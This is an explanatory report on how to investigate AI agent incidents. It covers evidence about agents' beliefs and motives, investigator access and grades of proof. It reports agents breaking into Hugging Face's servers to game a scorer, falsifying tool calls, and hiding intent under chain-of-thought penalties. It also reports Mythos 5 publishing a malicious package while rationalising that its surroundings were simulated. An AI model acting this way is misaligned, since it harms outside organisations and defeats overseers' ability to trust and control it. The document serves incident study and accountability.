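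The two kinds of cause also call for action by different people. The office firm can put a limit on its card the same afternoon, and the limit will work whatever made the agent buy the printer. Only the developer can retrain the model, and the firm could not easily check whether the retraining had worked.

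## What the agent believed and intended

Even if the office firm sets a spending limit, it needs to know why its agent bought the label printer to predict what the agent will do at the next obstacle. If the agent wrongly thought the manager had approved the purchase, a clearer approval process might help. If it knew it had no approval and bought the printer anyway, it would probably ignore the clearer process too.

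### Claims that depend on belief or intention

"Believed" and "intended" mainly describe people, and Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An incident report can use both words in a limited sense. An agent *believes* a claim if it relies on the claim when planning, gives answers that fit it, and changes its plan when it learns the claim is false. An agent *intends* an outcome if it adjusts its actions to reach that outcome, for example by trying a second shop when the first has sold out. Neither definition requires the agent to have experiences.

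Many findings need neither word.

| Statement in the firm's report | What the investigator has to establish |
|---|---|
| The agent paid £180 for a label printer | The purchase |
| The purchase broke the purchasing rules | The purchase and the rules the agent received |
| The agent thought the manager had approved it | A belief |
| The agent bought the printer to finish the address labels | An intention |
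| The agent recorded the printer as "paper" to mislead the manager | An intention, and a belief about what the manager would read |

Evidence about what an agent believes and intends comes from the reasons it states, patterns in its behaviour, and measurements of the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A claim about the agent's beliefs or intentions is strongest when these sources agree.

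Investigators can establish fairly firmly that OpenAI's agents falsely believed the scorer would check how they had obtained a flag. Within hours of starting their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they kept going for days because of this belief. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a message on the board calling the flag "NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT". The agents' behaviour also fits the belief. According to METR, they warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, and some risked failing their tasks to gather information about the scorer. They would have had no reason to take that risk if they had only professed the belief.

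### The chain of thought as testimony

An agent's chain of thought is often the only record of what the agent noticed and decided to disregard, though the agent may have reasons to distort it. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. A server log could show the attack, but not that the agents had recognised the limit.

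The reasoning also shows that the agents could hold back from something they thought was wrong, even while using an outside sandbox that agents had broken into. One agent found an email login in the sandbox and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a restricted dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first accepted the veto.

The agents left their chain of thought alone even though they expected a scorer to read their transcripts. METR's team isn't sure why, but suggests that because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it.

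Training that rewards or penalises a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence of intent. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a second language model could catch cheating by reading a model's chain of thought. When the researchers penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether any stage of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. If it did, reasoning that shows no intent to misbehave is weak evidence that the agent had none.

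Models also leave things out without any such pressure, as Anthropic acknowledges. An act may also have effects that its stated purpose doesn't mention. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about deceiving people in its searches, but one agent described its malicious change to a Hugging Face repository as temporary diagnostics, which would have misled anyone who reviewed the change.

Outside readers usually see an agent's reasoning second-hand. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 exact excerpts of reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish thirty of them, so METR paraphrased others and marked the passages where it was guessing at the meaning. AI analysts also chose many of the excerpts. Readers of the published report should check whether the agent wrote a particular phrase before drawing conclusions from it.

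### Testing what Mythos 5 said it believed

While it was publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic tested this claim by showing separate copies of the model individual tool outputs from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real about 1% of the time, attributed it to the simulation 72% of the time, and ignored the question 27% of the time.

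(Anthropic describes the 1% as three cases out of all the model's actions. Three cases are 1.1% of about 270, however, and the run had nearly 1,900 actions, so the comparison probably covers only part of the run.)

The gap shows that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system. But it reflects more than bias, because the copies had an easier task. Anthropic asked them directly whether each output was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original model's prompt also said it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason for doubt that the copies lacked.

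That reason should have weakened as the evidence accumulated. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each tool output is twice as likely if the internet is real than if it is simulated. The odds that the internet is real start at 1 to 99 and double with each independent output. After seven outputs they are 128 to 99, a probability of about 56%.

A model can resist this arithmetic by supposing that the simulation is a perfect replica. Every output would then look real whether or not the model was in a simulation, so no output would be evidence against the replica. Mythos 5 reasoned much like this when security companies' scanners installed its package and it assumed the scanners were scripted parts of the exercise. The idea is hard to believe because somebody would have had to build all this for one exercise.

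Anthropic next restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package, and added details such as genuine-looking certificate information to the preceding output. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took steps outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added details. In one replay it wrote that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

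Mythos 5 behaved differently when a single line of output stated unambiguously that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. In those replays it never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

Mythos 5 therefore responded to the difference between a real and a simulated target, but only when the text left no room for interpretation.

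### Asking the agent

Investigators can also cut off a stored transcript partway through, add a question, and have the model answer it. The answer comes from a new run of the model on the same text, so it is evidence of how the model interprets that text and only indirect evidence about the original run.

Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went live. It jumped back to about 40% when the software replaced earlier text with a summary for the second time. The model had found no new evidence at that point, so its stated belief seems to have depended heavily on how much of its own earlier argument it could still read.

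Admissions of possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, and the wording may have hinted that the questioner expected a confession. But the facts about the internet were the same in both versions, so at least some of the answers reflected something other than the evidence.

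Mythos 5 also changed its answers when questioned. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new. Of the cases where the model admitted that harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty in 56% and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

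Leading questions can push answers the other way. In 75% of answers, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it was authorised to enter the real company's system. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. Because these questions strongly suggested the answer, the concessions show that Opus 4.7 could see the problem when prompted, but they don't show that it saw the problem during the attack. In replays without such questions, its reasoning raised ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

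An agent may also act differently from how it says it would. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would carry on if it were certain that its target was real. The model said it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it then continued with its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its scope. Investigators can check an agent's account of its actions against the logs, but the logs don't record its motives.

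### Looking inside the model

Anthropic used two tools to look for beliefs that Mythos 5 didn't write down. A *natural language autoencoder* turns the model's activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The *template lens* scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

The template lens and the autoencoder both gave faint signs that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts about being in a simulation. In sentences where the model called its surroundings simulated, the lens picked up words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description suggested that something was real. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but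 according to the description, a real one had loaded.

These results are weak, partly because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions. Anthropic also gives no comparable figure for a run in which the environment really was simulated, so some of the 19% may be the ordinary background rate. Finally, a model has to represent the idea of a real payment page to write that the page isn't real, so finding that idea in its activations doesn't show that the model believed the page was real.

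Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. For 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be harmless, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and the autoencoder may have just been describing that argument.

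The comparison was slightly better for the internal research model. The same kind of signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which that model said it would stop for a real target but carried on. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but ten cases are too few to be strong evidence.

### Error, motivated reasoning or indifference

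In July, Anthropic made a claim about what its models believed, based mainly on what the models had written. It withdrew the claim in September because later tests showed that Mythos 5's statements didn't follow the evidence, varied with the audience and had little influence on its actions. Anthropic did not claim the opposite. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but concluded that the model's stated confidence was unjustified and "perhaps not genuine".

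Three readings of the model's conduct remain.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere error: Mythos 5 really took the internet for a simulation | The prompt ruled out internet access, and an unambiguous correction stopped the original route | Much greater doubt left its actions unchanged |
| Motivated reasoning: it interpreted the evidence so that it could continue | Copies judged the same outputs differently, and its estimate of the risk fell when someone challenged it | The copies lacked the prompt and the history, which could explain part of the difference |
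| Indifference: it did not much care whether the target was real | It never tested the question systematically, and wrote five times that its next step would work either way | It gave up the original route once told plainly that the host was real, and none of the five remarks came while it was considering a harmful action |

Training gives the first reading some support. Anthropic trains its models on many simulated tasks, so a model that guesses "simulation" when uncertain will usually have been right. In Anthropic's simulated replications of the incident, Mythos 5 never took a severely harmful action while stating that both the systems and the people were real. In 76% of the harmful runs it treated everything as simulated, and in 24% it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A sincere agent would show this pattern, but so would an agent that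 made up whatever story justified its plan. The switch from claiming that the systems were fake to claiming that the people were fake looks more like the behavior of the second kind of agent.

Motivated reasoning fits the whole set of results best, though the model could have reasoned this way without knowing it. An investigator could test this further by keeping the evidence fixed and changing which conclusion the agent's task requires. If Mythos 5 judged the same certificate genuine when its task required a real website, and fake when its task required a simulated one, sincere error would become much less plausible.

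A finding of recklessness doesn't have to wait for this question. Let *p* be the probability that the target is real, *B* the benefit of continuing if it is simulated, and *H* the harm if it is real. Continuing is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is a hundred times the benefit, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. That ratio is invented, but the harm of attacking a stranger's systems is plausibly at least a hundred times the benefit of winning an exercise. Mythos 5 gave 5% in the exchange described above, and during the incident it wrote only that it was "fairly confident" of being in a simulation. Even if both statements were completely sincere, they expressed enough doubt that it should have stopped.

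The same reasoning applies to Opus 4.7, which called the company real in 89% of answers and never claimed it was simulated. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A 25% chance of attacking an unconnected company is far above any reasonable limit.

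The internal research model is a better candidate for an honest mistake. It spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real, and some of its evidence did point to a simulation. It still leaned towards that convenient answer, reading 31% of the evidence as showing the internet was real, while a separate copy read 66% that way. But its stated belief clearly influenced what it did. It backed away in every replay when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the surroundings were real, and in none when the sentence said they were simulated. An investigator should therefore assess each run separately, even when several agents give the same excuse.

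### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in largely agree on what the agents did but differ over why. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face infers from the intruder's actions that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions. The inference was reasonable because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or the related exercise CyberGym, and to their solutions.

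METR's team had access to the agents' reasoning and reached a different conclusion. Its AI analysts read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, in the hour when the most agents joined, and tagged every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
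| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the top two reasons, since 97 expressed one and 89 expressed the other. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which was the main motive. The analysts judged that it was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

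Those percentages are rough because METR's team didn't check the tags in detail and often found the two motives hard to tell apart. An agent might want an old transcript to get the answer in it or to learn how the scorer had treated that answer. The sample also leaves out the agents that opened the way into Hugging Face before the rush. The restricted dataset that the message board's founder had wanted contained another model's attempts at CyberGym. JAN183411, the first agent to run commands on a Hugging Face server, hoped to find earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task. It thought even failed attempts might contain new ideas.

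OpenAI combines the two explanations. It says that looking up solutions online was "a primary driver" of the incident, and that reasoning about the scorer often kept agents attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the correct flag.

METR's ranking is more convincing for the main body of agents, because they had little use for an answer key. Most already had the correct flag, and many were sure that their task was impossible. They thought they still needed a way to make the flag look legitimate. An investigator could have inferred this without reading any reasoning, because the agents held correct flags and didn't submit them. But that evidence was in OpenAI's records, and Hugging Face could see only what the agents did after they arrived.

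If the ranking is right, an operator who kept solutions and old transcripts out of reach would have removed the main motive of only about 30 of these 100 agents.

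## Who may investigate and what counts as proof

Hugging Face and METR disagreed about the agents' motive largely because only METR could read the agents' reasoning. Investigators' access to evidence limits what they can prove, and the organisation under investigation often controls that access.

### Full, partial and outside-only access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model around three levels of access. An investigator with full (*white-box*) access has the model's weights, training data and training records. Partial (*grey-box*) access covers records of the model in use, such as logs, prompts, tool calls and settings. An investigator with outside-only (*black-box*) access sees inputs, outputs and timing, plus whatever the provider agrees to share.

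An invented case illustrates the levels. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction, and three parties investigate.

| Investigator | Access | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Full | Poisoned examples in the model's later training caused the steering | High |
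| Advice firm | Partial | A suspect document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator | Outside only | The harmful behaviour was systematic, but its cause is unclear | Low |

The regulator also finds that the provider has updated the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a dated, checkable record of the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced a behaviour.

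The evidence that is lost fastest, such as the text assembled for a single model call, survives only if someone set up recording beforehand. Weights and training data last much longer and often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer. The organisation that an agent harms may therefore have the least chance of learning why the agent acted as it did.

Nobody has yet tested the proposed model across a set of real investigations, and it ties confidence levels too closely to the investigator's access. Hugging Face had only outside access to OpenAI's models, yet its logs were the best evidence of what its own servers had returned. An investigator should set a confidence level for each claim separately.

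### The operator, the victim and an independent body

The operator usually has the most evidence and the strongest reason to interpret that evidence in its own favour, so its admissions deserve more trust than its excuses. Anthropic made such an admission when it withdrew an explanation that had favoured its own models.

A victim can see only what happened on its own systems. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces and for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. Ticong (2026) argues in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that the traces would let researchers reconstruct events without relying entirely on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could have removed live passwords and details of exploitable flaws before releasing the traces. It promised a technical report but at that point had not publicly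 agreed to either request.

That report, published in August, is a poor substitute for traces. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it is almost entirely text and omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, whereas Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its systems. Anthropic went further in the Mythos 5 case by publishing the whole transcript, though this was easier for a single run than for 1,300.

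Victims have interests of their own, including compensation and a reputation for good security. An independent body has neither the operator's nor the victim's stake in the outcome, but someone has to give it access. Unlike a court, which can order a company to hand over records, METR had to negotiate for access.

### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

In July, METR proposed that AI companies log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. According to The Decoder, investigators would mainly ask what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do the work or at least review it.

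On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower inquiry with seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did this change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement did not cover whether the conduct belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

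The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the package repository on 26 June, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's remit did not allow it to check whether the June access was the first, and nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later.

METR's team was originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but it couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the model behind most of the attack. It took no payment apart from free computing credits.

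OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to describe the scope and general terms of the work, and it opened its report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

METR and OpenAI published their reports on the same day, but neither report verifies the other. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report in advance, and the agreement didn't cover checking its claims.

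### Objections to the inquiry

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Critics objected that the period investigated excluded the agents' first message boards in May and their later takeover of more of OpenAI's infrastructure. Without the main model, the team also couldn't restart runs to test what had caused the agents' conduct.

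A more basic objection is that the investigators were not independent of OpenAI, which chose the data, could remove text, and will decide whether to invite them again. Some critics would prefer investigators with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an air crash.

METR concedes that its team knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It still stands by its findings, and it credits OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data on request.

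That defence is fairly convincing for what the report does say. A team trying to please OpenAI would be unlikely to stress that hundreds of agents joined the attack, or that some had falsified their own transcripts. Pressure of this kind is more likely to affect the report's tone and what it leaves out, which readers can't check. The defence also doesn't address the complaint about scope, because even a candid report would leave out the questions the team had agreed not to ask.

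### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September Anthropic announced broader terms for an investigation of its own four incidents. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

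METR does not appear to have published the results. If the first eight weeks began with the announcement, they would have ended in early November. In late November, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* listed its past assessments, but none was identifiable as a report on the incidents. An extension or a long redaction process could explain this.

METR published two other studies of Anthropic in the autumn, under quite different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

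METR's evaluators had much deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Deep access can therefore make an investigator's conclusions better informed without making them easier for readers to check.

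In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face about it becoming an evaluator.

### Four grades of proof

Whoever investigates, readers need to know how well the evidence supports each finding. A report can use four grades.

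| Grade | Example | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent records | OpenAI's agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | The same error in both records, or a shared source that nobody noticed |
| One record | Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number | A false or missing entry |
| Inference | The Hugging Face intruder wanted the test solutions | Another explanation that fits the same facts |
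| The agent's word alone | Mythos 5 believed that the internet was simulated | Evidence that the statement was mistaken or insincere |

Two records are independent if different systems wrote them and neither was copied from the other. It helps if different organisations kept them too. Hugging Face reports that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show them losing access at that time, so these two records are independent. METR and OpenAI give times seven minutes apart for the first command on a Hugging Face server, but both worked from OpenAI's records. Their agreement is a check on the analysis, though the finding still rests on one company's evidence until Hugging Face's logs confirm it.

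The examples for the two lower grades are already in doubt. METR read the transcripts and found that the test solutions seemed to be a secondary motive for most of the agents, and Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Mythos 5 believed.

The same transcript can support different grades of proof for different claims. It records that the agent wrote "the manager has approved this", but its only evidence that the manager had approved is the agent's own statement.

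The grades describe the kind of support for a finding, not the probability that it is true. One bank record may be more reliable than two badly kept logs, and an inference from many separate facts can be very strong. The grades also aren't legal standards of proof. US civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

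### Tying each claim to its source

Suppose the office firm's draft report says, "The agent spent £180 on a label printer because it believed the manager had approved the purchase." This sentence contains several claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Claim | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The firm paid the shop £180 | Bank statement, 14 May; shop's order record | Two independent records |
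| Run purchase-0431 placed the order | Order number in event 22 of the transcript; same number in the shop's record | Two independent records |
| Nobody approved this payment | Empty approval field in event 22 | One record |
| The agent wanted to finish the address labels | Printer jam at event 17; search for printers at event 18 | Inference |
| The agent believed it had approval | One sentence of reasoning before event 22 | The agent's word alone |

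The firm can now state the first two claims plainly and qualify the third. It could also check the manager's messages for that day. If they contain no approval either, a second record would support the third claim.

METR's report uses "OpenAI stated" for claims that came from the company and puts paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets. Readers can therefore tell a quotation from an interpretation without seeing the transcript.

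A finding produced with an AI analyst's help needs a record of how it was reached. Losey, in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, advises organisations to preserve AI-assisted reconstructions along with the raw records. The office firm would save the analyst's model version, instructions and full output so that someone else could repeat the search or find any mistakes.

### Agent records in US courts

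A US federal court first asks whether a record is *authentic*. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a log, the party can do this by describing the system that wrote it and showing that the system produces accurate results.

Since December 2017, courts have often been able to accept a written certificate from a qualified person in place of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which an examiner typically verifies by comparing hashes. The other side can still challenge the certificate. If OpenAI's transcripts came before a court, whoever certified the system as accurate would have to explain the false tool calls in at least 96 of them.

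Authenticating a record doesn't prove that its contents are true. The rule against hearsay restricts the use of statements made outside court. It applies to statements by people, and courts have generally not applied it to output that a machine generates by itself. An agent's chain of thought is an awkward fit for that category, because it reads like testimony but nobody can cross-examine the agent.

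A proposed Rule 707 would close part of this gap. If a party offered machine-generated output that would normally need an expert witness, but did not call one, the output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. That standard requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

The proposed rule would probably matter little for the office firm's ordinary purchase log. But if the firm relied on an AI analyst's conclusion that no other run had used the card, it would need to support that conclusion with evidence such as the share of planted cases the analyst catches. The federal judiciary published the proposed rule for comment in August 2025. It is not in force, and under the normal procedure it could not take effect before December 2027.

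### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

A court can only examine records that somebody kept. The EU's AI Act sets rules for record-keeping and incident reporting for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and essential services. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the main provisions. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, Article 19 covers keeping the logs, Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and Article 73 requires providers to report them.

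The logs must generally be kept for at least six months. Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of an incident.

| Law | What developers or providers must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware, or sooner in the gravest cases | Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
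| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

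An EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a general-purpose model. It is less clear how this duty applies to a research model that a company never put on the market, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

California's narrow definition covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It covers deception by a model if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it does not qualify as a loss of control. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' false tool calls, meant to fool a scorer, qualify as deception.

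An unauthorised £180 purchase would fall outside all four sets of rules, as would many larger losses. The firm would then depend on its own contracts and the logs it routinely keeps.

Under these laws, reports also go to public authorities, not directly to the organisation whose systems an agent entered. Data-protection laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach.

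### What late notice costs

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay like this can lower the grade of almost every finding. Suppose a portal keeps its access logs for 90 days, an agent breaks in on 15 June and the operator gives notice on 15 September. The notice arrives after 92 days, so the portal has already deleted the entries for 15 June. Investigators may still have the agent's transcript, which the operator holds, but it is now the only support for a finding that two independent records could have supported.

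Missing records weaken conclusions about limited harm the most. To show that an agent opened only a few files, investigators need a complete log of what the portal sent out. Without that log, they can report only that no other files appear in the transcript, which is a weaker claim, especially if parts of the transcript are missing.

The victim also loses the chance to copy its systems as the agent left them, and any stolen credential may keep working in the meantime. Hugging Face was better placed in July because it had found the intrusion itself and saved some of the intruder's logs.

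A reporting deadline wouldn't necessarily have prevented the delay, because it generally runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, about seven months later. By then, even a log kept for the EU's six-month minimum could have been deleted, and that minimum doesn't cover the web server logs of an outside organisation that an agent entered.
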